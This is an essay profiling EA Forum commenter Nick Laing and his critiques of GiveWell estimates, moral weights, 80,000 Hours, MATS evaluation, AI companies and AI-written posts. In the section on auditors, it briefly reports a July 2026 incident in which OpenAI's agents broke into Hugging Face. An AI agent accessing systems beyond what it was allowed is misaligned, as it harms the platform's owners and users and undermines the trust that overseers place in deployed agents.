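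A month later Laing spent 90 minutes checking a GiveWell estimate for New Incentives, a charity that gives small payments to Nigerian parents who have their children vaccinated. GiveWell had written that its $120 million in grants had prevented 27,000 deaths and that the programme had grown to serve 1.5 million children. It also estimated that 81% of the children would have been vaccinated anyway. Laing reasoned that the charity had therefore caused 285,000 vaccinations, so preventing 27,000 deaths would mean it had saved the lives of 9.5% of those children.

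He then worked out the highest share of unvaccinated children he could believe vaccines would save. He assumed that a quarter of these children die before the age of five, that birth complications, newborn illness and malaria cause half of those deaths, and that vaccines could prevent 40% of the rest. That gives 5%, or about 14,000 deaths prevented, roughly half of GiveWell's figure.

A GiveWell researcher replied that 1.5 million was the enrolment for a single year. The grants would reach about 6.3 million children between 2020 and 2026, resulting in 1.2 million extra vaccinations and, using Laing's own figure of 5%, as many as 60,000 deaths averted. Laing accepted this, and GiveWell reworded the sentence that had misled him. He also asked about an adjustment that adds 0.75 deaths averted from other causes for every death the vaccines avert directly. GiveWell acknowledged that this was a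 major uncertainty and that it did not specify which other deaths the vaccines prevented.

Ten days after his post, GiveWell found a separate mistake that had made its estimate too low. GiveWell's *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* raises the figure from 27,000 to about 45,000, which is just under 4% of the extra children vaccinated and below Laing's ceiling. GiveWell also called its focus on the full $120 million misleading, because part of the money was still unspent. It now focuses on the first $17 million, which it estimates averted 7,900 deaths, compared with the 4,300 it had predicted.

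Laing was therefore wrong to think the estimate too high, but GiveWell's review supports his broader position. A grant for vitamin A supplements in Nigeria, which GiveWell had expected to avert 2,200 deaths, now looks likely to avert about 450, because new data showed less vitamin A deficiency and more children already getting supplements. GiveWell concluded that it had spoken too little with local officials and experts, and has since increased its site visits. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* lists too few outside checks on coverage, costs and impact among the organization's remaining weaknesses.

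### Speculative grants without published reviews

Laing has wanted similar reviews from Open Philanthropy since 2023, when he asked for a list of its hits-based grants and for examples that had clearly succeeded. Open Philanthropy had described hits-based giving in 2016 as an approach in which a funder backs many long shots and expects a few large successes to make up for the failures. In 2026 Laing wrote that he had asked for a review several times and that enough years had passed to see what had worked.

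By then he thought careful cost-effectiveness estimates were losing their influence over global health funding. His example was a new $170 million Coefficient Giving fund for technical support to governments. He said the fund's own head admitted there was little evidence for it. He expected much of the new money coming into the field to go to speculative projects too, because technology donors like risk and because large sums are easier to spend that way.

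His request is reasonable even if one favors taking risks. Most long shots fail, so one failure is weak evidence about whether a funder chooses well, and outsiders can judge only from the whole set of grants. Technical support would still be hard to review, because nobody can observe what a ministry would have done without it.

Laing also thinks that large charities hide their failures because admitting them drives donors away. He praises GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, for reporting the theft of more than $1 million in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He says he has seen much unreported failure and corruption in northern Uganda and sometimes agreed to keep quiet so that the charity involved would fix part of the problem. His silence may have helped patients, but it also prevents others from checking those cases.

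### Moral weights and animal welfare

Laing has also criticised a project outside his field. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had estimated how intensely different animals can feel pleasure and pain compared with humans. Effective altruists use these "moral weights" to compare spending on animals with spending on people. In October 2024, during a Forum debate on that choice, he published *Is RP’s Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, which identifies four decisions that favored animals:

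- The researchers were mostly sympathetic to animal welfare, and he found no public sceptic among them. He gave no number for the effect.
- They counted only pleasure and pain as welfare, which he thought raised the animals' scores by 1.5 to 10 times.
- They gave little weight to the number of neurons, which he thought raised the scores by 1.5 to 5 times. A pig has about 200 times fewer neurons than a human, but its final score was only half the human one.
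- They treated a behaviour such as fear as equal evidence of feeling in a pig and in a human, which he guessed raised the scores by 2 to 10 times.

Multiplied together, these suggest the scores could be 5 to 500 times too high. Laing said he was not claiming that any of the decisions was wrong. Bob Fischer, who led the project, replied that the only thing that mattered was whether they were wrong. He said that to lower the scores, Laing would need a reason to think that neurons track the intensity of pain, or a principled way to discount behaviour. Fischer also listed choices that had counted against animals, such as treating a trait as absent when nobody had studied it. David Mathers, who had a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness and had briefly worked on the project, said he knew of no philosopher or scientist who held that more neurons produce more intense experience. He later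 added that he hadn't searched properly.

Laing had originally put the effect of neuron counts at 5 to 100 times. Another user, Vasco Grilo, showed what this required. Rethink Priorities scored a chicken at 0.332 of a human, while neurons alone would give 0.00244. If neurons receive a weight *w*, the combined score is:

*w* × 0.00244 + (1 − *w*) × 0.332

Dividing the chicken's score by 100 requires giving neurons 99.7% of the weight. Laing apologised and lowered the top of his range from 100 to 5, which would still require about 81%. Grilo also calculated that, even with all of Laing's original deductions, campaigns for better treatment of chickens would be nearly four times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities.

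The Forum's staff featured the post as one of the two best in the debate and thought its point about behaviour was especially likely to come up again. In June 2025 Laing followed it with *Someone should commission new moral weights work in the next year*, in which he asks for a second team to start almost from scratch. This is a better remedy than his multipliers because a separate team could show how much the answer depends on who does the work.

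Laing has complained that animal welfare threads are less open to criticism, and that readers there downvote reasonable comments that they would merely disagree with elsewhere. One advocate replied that his expertise is in global health, so he may not know when an objection already has a standard answer. Several others thought the comment in question was thoughtful and did not deserve its low score. One experienced user's strong vote can move a comment by up to ten points, so the low score may have come from a single person.

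Laing shares some of the concerns of animal welfare advocates. In September 2024 he urged them to lobby the Gates Foundation over its support for large poultry farms in Africa, in a quick take that had 115 points in the copy kept at NickLaing. He also takes seriously the argument that saving human lives may increase animal suffering because people eat meat, but he objected to calling it the "meat eater problem", which seemed to him to blame some of the poorest people on earth. He wrote that many people in northern Uganda, where he lives, eat meat only once or twice a month, mostly from animals that roam around the homestead and look happy to him. One commenter doubted that anyone could tell whether the animals were happy, since people going through a bad time can struggle to judge even whether their own lives are good on balance.

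## His views on AI and its place in effective altruism

Laing thinks AI is dangerous, and he also uses it in his clinics. He questions how much of effective altruism's attention AI should take, criticises AI safety groups for offering little evidence for their work, and is sceptical about letting AI companies judge what is safe. He has no specialist training in AI, and apart from one long post he has set out these views in short comments on the EA Forum.

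### The risks of AI

In September 2023 Laing praised the researcher Ajeya Cotra for explaining AI clearly on the Freakonomics podcast. In July 2025 he urged Forum users to share an episode of The Rest Is Politics, a popular British podcast, because it had one of the most compelling explanations of AI risk he had heard. He disliked only co-host Rory Stewart's proposal that England and the EU build their own "honest" models. By 2026 he was writing about both near-term and long-term risks to humanity. He doesn't give a probability of catastrophe or a date for advanced AI in any of these posts.

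Laing usually leaves the technical questions to specialists. In a quick take from the second half of 2026, he asked biosecurity experts about researchers who had used AI to design new viruses and then publicised the result. The researchers had worked only on viruses that infect bacteria and had excluded viruses that infect complex organisms from the training data. He wanted to know whether those safeguards were enough or whether the work did more harm than good.

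He is less sure what to say about jobs and creative work. In the same thread he discussed the writer Naomi Klein's case against the leading AI companies, which he thought summed up one of the best ethical arguments against them. He replied that the purpose of commercial AI is to make people better off, and that losing jobs could be fine if everyone shared in the prosperity. But he broadly accepted that AI relies on the best human work, and admitted he had no great answer for friends who raise this. One commenter pointed out that companies now pay many people to record themselves working, so much of the newer training data isn't stolen. Another complained that AI companies want their products treated like human learners but avoid the accountability a human employee would face.

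### Asking 80,000 Hours for more near-termist careers

Laing's longest argument about which causes get attention is a 2023 post about 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that came out of effective altruism. On the Forum, "near-termists" prioritise people and animals alive now, and "longtermists" prioritise the long-run future. 80,000 Hours mostly promoted longtermist careers. Laing suggested that 20% to 30% of its content should cover near-termist careers, and that this content should be easy to find. At the time, readers had to scroll past space governance to reach factory farming and easily preventable illness, which were 19th and 20th on its list of problems.

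He calls himself mostly near-termist, but he argued from longtermist premises so that longtermists could agree without changing their values. He assumed that longtermist causes are by far the most important, that near-termist causes appeal to more of the public, and that many people first meet effective altruism through 80,000 Hours. He added that he didn't necessarily believe all of this. He gave four reasons for the change:

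- Some people who came for near-termist causes would later move to longtermist ones.
- Near-termist causes make a more attractive "front door", so the movement would grow.
- Some people will never do longtermist work, because of their beliefs, age or training, but could still find a much better near-termist career.
- The site would show newcomers and journalists that effective altruists care about people alive today.

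For a committed longtermist, the first reason matters most. It works only if:

extra readers attracted × share who later choose longtermist work > readers diverted from longtermist work

Laing had come across many Forum users who seemed to have made that move, but he had no figures for either side. He gave three arguments against his own proposal: that it could divert people, that promoting near-termist careers mainly to recruit longtermists would be somewhat dishonest, and that 80,000 Hours exists to improve careers and has no duty to enlarge the movement.

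One reader described an experience that supports Laing's first reason. They were interested in global health, found 80,000 Hours at medical school in 2019, and went on to research global catastrophic risks. They estimated a 20% to 40% chance that they would not have applied for its advice if they had known how longtermist it was. The story also illustrates Laing's worry about honesty, since the reader applied partly because they had misunderstood the organisation. It does not show how many people more near-termist content would divert.

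A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had no plans for more near-termist articles. It had just put a broad career guide at the centre of its site, and its podcast and job board still covered near-termist work. With limited staff, it expected to do more good by improving the site for people in mid-career. A colleague who worked on its one-to-one advice wrote that she was always sad to hear that people thought 80,000 Hours didn't care about present suffering. She pointed to Probably Good, a newer careers organisation that covers a wider range of causes. Laing admired its advice for doctors but guessed that 80,000 Hours got at least 100 times as much traffic. He also found the 80,000 Hours website cold and suggested adding some of her comment to it.

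Another commenter doubted that the two labels divided causes cleanly. Many people who work on AI safety expect the danger within years, so for them it is a near-term problem. Laing agreed that the terms were fuzzy and said he used them because everyone else did. The overlap is a serious problem for his proposal, because someone who cares only about people alive today could still put AI first if they expected the danger soon enough.

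### The 2025 turn to AI

In March 2025, by contrast, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. It now thought that companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030 and that there was little time to influence the outcome before laws and norms were settled. It would keep its old articles online but promote those on other subjects less, and it would hold non-AI jobs to a higher standard before listing them. It expected to do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI.

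The reader who made the most detailed objection in the comments found the new direction exciting but wanted it under a new name. She argued that newer groups could not soon replace a careers service refined over thirteen years, with a trusted brand and a high search ranking. She also thought people working on nuclear war and pandemics would matter even more if AGI were five years away. A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still build one, but its existing site did not convey how urgent it thought AI was. The staff member added that work on nuclear and biological risks would still count if it helped the arrival of AGI go well.

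On 21 March Laing thanked the staff, at least five of whom had answered critics. He wrote that their replies had helped him understand the decision and made the organisation seem kinder, but he did not say he agreed with it. Six days later he complained that the Forum was becoming "a little thin on the ground" for people interested in global health, and promised to comment on anything they posted. In July he congratulated 80,000 Hours on a video about AI that had reached 2.5 million views. He seems to have accepted that 80,000 Hours would specialise in AI and to have turned to keeping up discussion of global health on the Forum.

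In July 2024, the Forum held a debate on whether the welfare of AI systems should be a priority, which the organisers defined as receiving at least 5% of the movement's funding. Laing thought 5% was too high and suggested 1%, then moved to 2% after the user Jason pointed out that a 1% bar would allow up to 100 priorities.

### Who has to show results

In July 2023, Laing wrote with "low certainty" that development organisations seemed to face harder scrutiny than AI organisations, funders and community-building groups. He wanted more scrutiny of the others rather than less of development organisations. His comment came after the Happier Lives Institute, a small charity evaluator that measures wellbeing by asking people how they feel, asked Forum users for between $200,000 and $1 million. The request drew more than 60 comments, many attacking the institute's analysis of StrongMinds, a charity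 that treats depression in Africa. Laing agreed with much of the criticism but thought the institute had suffered for publishing its work and answering questions.

A user called lilly replied that people check global health organisations more closely largely because they produce more data to check. She also thought it made sense to compare organisations that compete for the same donors, and that GiveWell's standards were the right ones for the institute because its money would probably come from people who would otherwise give through GiveWell. Jason added that nobody can sensibly ask a biosecurity programme how many pandemics it has prevented. He also said that people could criticise the institute under their own names because it had little power, while recent critics of AI labs had used pseudonyms and relied on data they could not reveal.

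These replies explain the difference well, but only some of them justify it. Although an AI safety group can't count the catastrophes it has averted, it can find out whether its training courses change what people do. Laing took up that question three years later.

### A randomised trial for MATS

In 2026 a Forum post criticised AI safety training programmes for publishing little evidence that they work. One of them was MATS, a fellowship that pairs promising researchers with experienced mentors. The post proposed comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. Laing thought programmes should certainly do this but considered it weak evidence, because a programme could do the comparison privately and publish it only if the results looked good. He proposed that MATS fill one round by lottery among its best applicants, then follow those who were selected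 and those who weren't for three to five years.

Ryan Kidd of the MATS programme already had survey results from a report two years earlier, in which 78% of the former fellows who responded said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS. The head of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said the organisation would not exist without MATS. Laing answered that surveys of participants are among the weakest forms of evidence, and that in global health he would want something stronger before anyone spent millions.

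Kidd had three main objections to a lottery. He expected AGI within a few years, so even one slightly weaker group of fellows could be a significant loss. The mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS can't make them accept others. The most important results, such as new research organisations, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear. He also argued that judging AI safety work requires scarce expertise, because nobody can directly observe a reduction in the risk of human extinction.

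Nick Laing replied that understanding AI safety and measuring impact are different skills, and that an evaluator could use complicated criteria as long as they were clear before the study began. He thought a trial might show, for example, that fellows found more jobs but not better ones, or that fewer of them went on to make AI more capable instead of safer. If the candidates were about equally good, he saw no great harm in randomising one round, though he accepted that a lottery would be harsh on the best applicants.

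An organiser at ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, added that the best three participants in a class of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined, so a study of people near the cutoff would miss those who matter most. A lottery could include them, but rare successes would still be hard to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that MATS admits 100 of 200 good applicants at random. If 80% of the fellows and 60% of the others found jobs in AI safety, the difference would be about three times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. If 2% of the fellows and 1% of the others founded an organisation, the difference would be only about 0.6 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

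Laing's trial could therefore test whether MATS helps people into the field, but it would show little about whether the program produces the next Apollo. The strongest practical objection is the mentors' freedom to choose, though MATS could ask each mentor to approve more candidates than they had room for, then pick among them by lot. Kidd's point about urgency is a better argument for the original proposal. As another commenter noted, comparing past applicants would not make any group of fellows worse.

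### Company heads, auditors and regulation

In February 2024 Laing asked why people treated AI company heads such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as "thought leaders" in AI safety. Their job is to make their companies grow, so he considered them "far too compromised" to speak freely about the dangers of growth. He compared them to tobacco bosses on smoking and oil bosses on climate change. He still wanted people to study what they said, because their plans affect everyone, but he would look to people without that conflict for guidance.

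A user called Nick K. asked who actually saw Altman or Hassabis that way, but thought there was perhaps a case for Amodei, because Anthropic's commitment to safety was at least plausible. Laing said he often saw it in public debate and sometimes on the Forum, but gave no examples when Nick K. asked for them. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect, because tobacco companies denied for decades that smoking was dangerous, while all three men signed a public statement in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. Their conflict of interest is more likely to affect what they say should be done about the danger, especially whether their own companies should stop.

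Laing was wary even when a company appeared to act on principle. In early 2026 Anthropic refused US government terms that would have removed limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons from its contract. On 2 March Laing wrote that the press was putting a halo on Amodei, which felt "a bit icky", and that the company could hardly have hoped for better publicity. He suspected the refusal would be good for business as well as moral. One commenter doubted that a private company should set policy for the military through a contract. Another replied that democracy is a weak reason to object, because the people the US military acts against have no vote in its decisions.

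By about autumn 2026, Laing was using stronger language. He called Anthropic and OpenAI "selfish animals by nature" that might sometimes do the right thing because of good people inside them, and he expected them to get worse after selling shares to the public. He wrote that self-regulation by harmful companies never works, and that a company creating its own independent auditor was almost a contradiction in terms. "Never" is too sweeping, and he offered no evidence for it, but the incentives he describes are real.

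He was more forgiving of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Its staff and funders overlap heavily with those of the companies it checks, and he called it compromised and "far from ideal". But he thought its checks might be the best available, and he objected to calling its connections completely unacceptable. As an example, he wrote that METR had revealed more than OpenAI had about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

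METR's account of its independence, which elizabethbarnes posted in *elizabethbarnes s quick takes*, answers the part of the charge about direct payment. METR said it had never accepted payment from leading AI companies for running evaluations. It also said it needed staff who understood the latest safety research, so it had to hire people who might otherwise work for those companies, which helps explain the personal overlap that worries Laing.

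He would prefer governments to place auditors inside AI companies, as they do with banks, but he didn't expect this to happen soon. In an undated comment, he asked how many "warning shots" governments would need before they regulated AI, and whether having to shut down their own websites might help. He sees some hope in middle powers, countries other than the United States and China. On the day he learned that OpenAI's technology had been involved in a hack in Australia, he wrote that these countries probably had the strongest motive to make AI go well and less to lose. He found it absurd to think that only the two largest powers mattered, since both depend on trade with everyone else. He did not say how middle powers should use that leverage.

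Laing disagreed with a post that predicted messy politics over the welfare of AI systems. He wrote that politicians of all parties would deny that AI systems deserve moral consideration and pass laws to match. He thought this was reasonable while AI still threatened people, because most people protect themselves and their communities first. He supported spending a fair amount on research into AI welfare, but doubted the research would have much practical use for a long time.

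### Labelling AI-written posts

Laing has had more visible influence on the smaller question of how the Forum treats text written by AI. On 20 February 2026 he asked whether moderators could run an AI detector in the background. He was happy for people to use AI for research, brainstorming and testing arguments, but he wanted them to write the final words themselves. He thought AI made everyone sound alike and had already ruined discussion on LinkedIn.

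Brad West, another user, replied that AI could cut a week of drafting to an hour or two, and that he would never share many of his ideas without it. Others argued that it helps people who think clearly but struggle to write. Siobhan Ball called it a leveller because readers often dismiss good points that are badly expressed. Laing answered that most good ideas fit into a couple of rough paragraphs, and that he hadn't been impressed by the Forum posts that relied heavily on AI.

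The next day he ran a poll, *How much of a post are you comfortable for AI to write?* (NickLaing, 2026). He asked only about who writes the words, not who had the ideas. Ball began at 100%, but became unsure after a few days' thought and credited Laing with changing her mind. A member of the Forum's staff said the discussion and poll were useful for a policy they were already revising.

The resulting EA Forum policy on AI-generated posts cites Laing's poll, though a moderator noted that some voters had imagined an AI that wrote as well as people do. Moderators are more likely to move AI-generated posts off the front page because these posts tend to be worse. In one of the Forum's examples, a user gives an AI some bullet points and publishes the result unedited. The post is bad, so moderators move it to the user's personal blog.

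Laing later argued for labels on posts written with AI, comparing them to labels that show food safety or country of origin. He said that using AI was "no sin", but that readers should know beforehand so they can decide whether to read closely, skim or skip the post. He praised Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and didn't mind if detectors somewhat overstated AI's share of posts written with a lot of it.

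Laing knew from experience that a label can also be wrong about someone who used no AI. LessWrong, a related discussion site, had rejected his first comment there as AI-written, although he says he never uses AI for his online writing. The moderators restored it days later, after the discussion had moved on.
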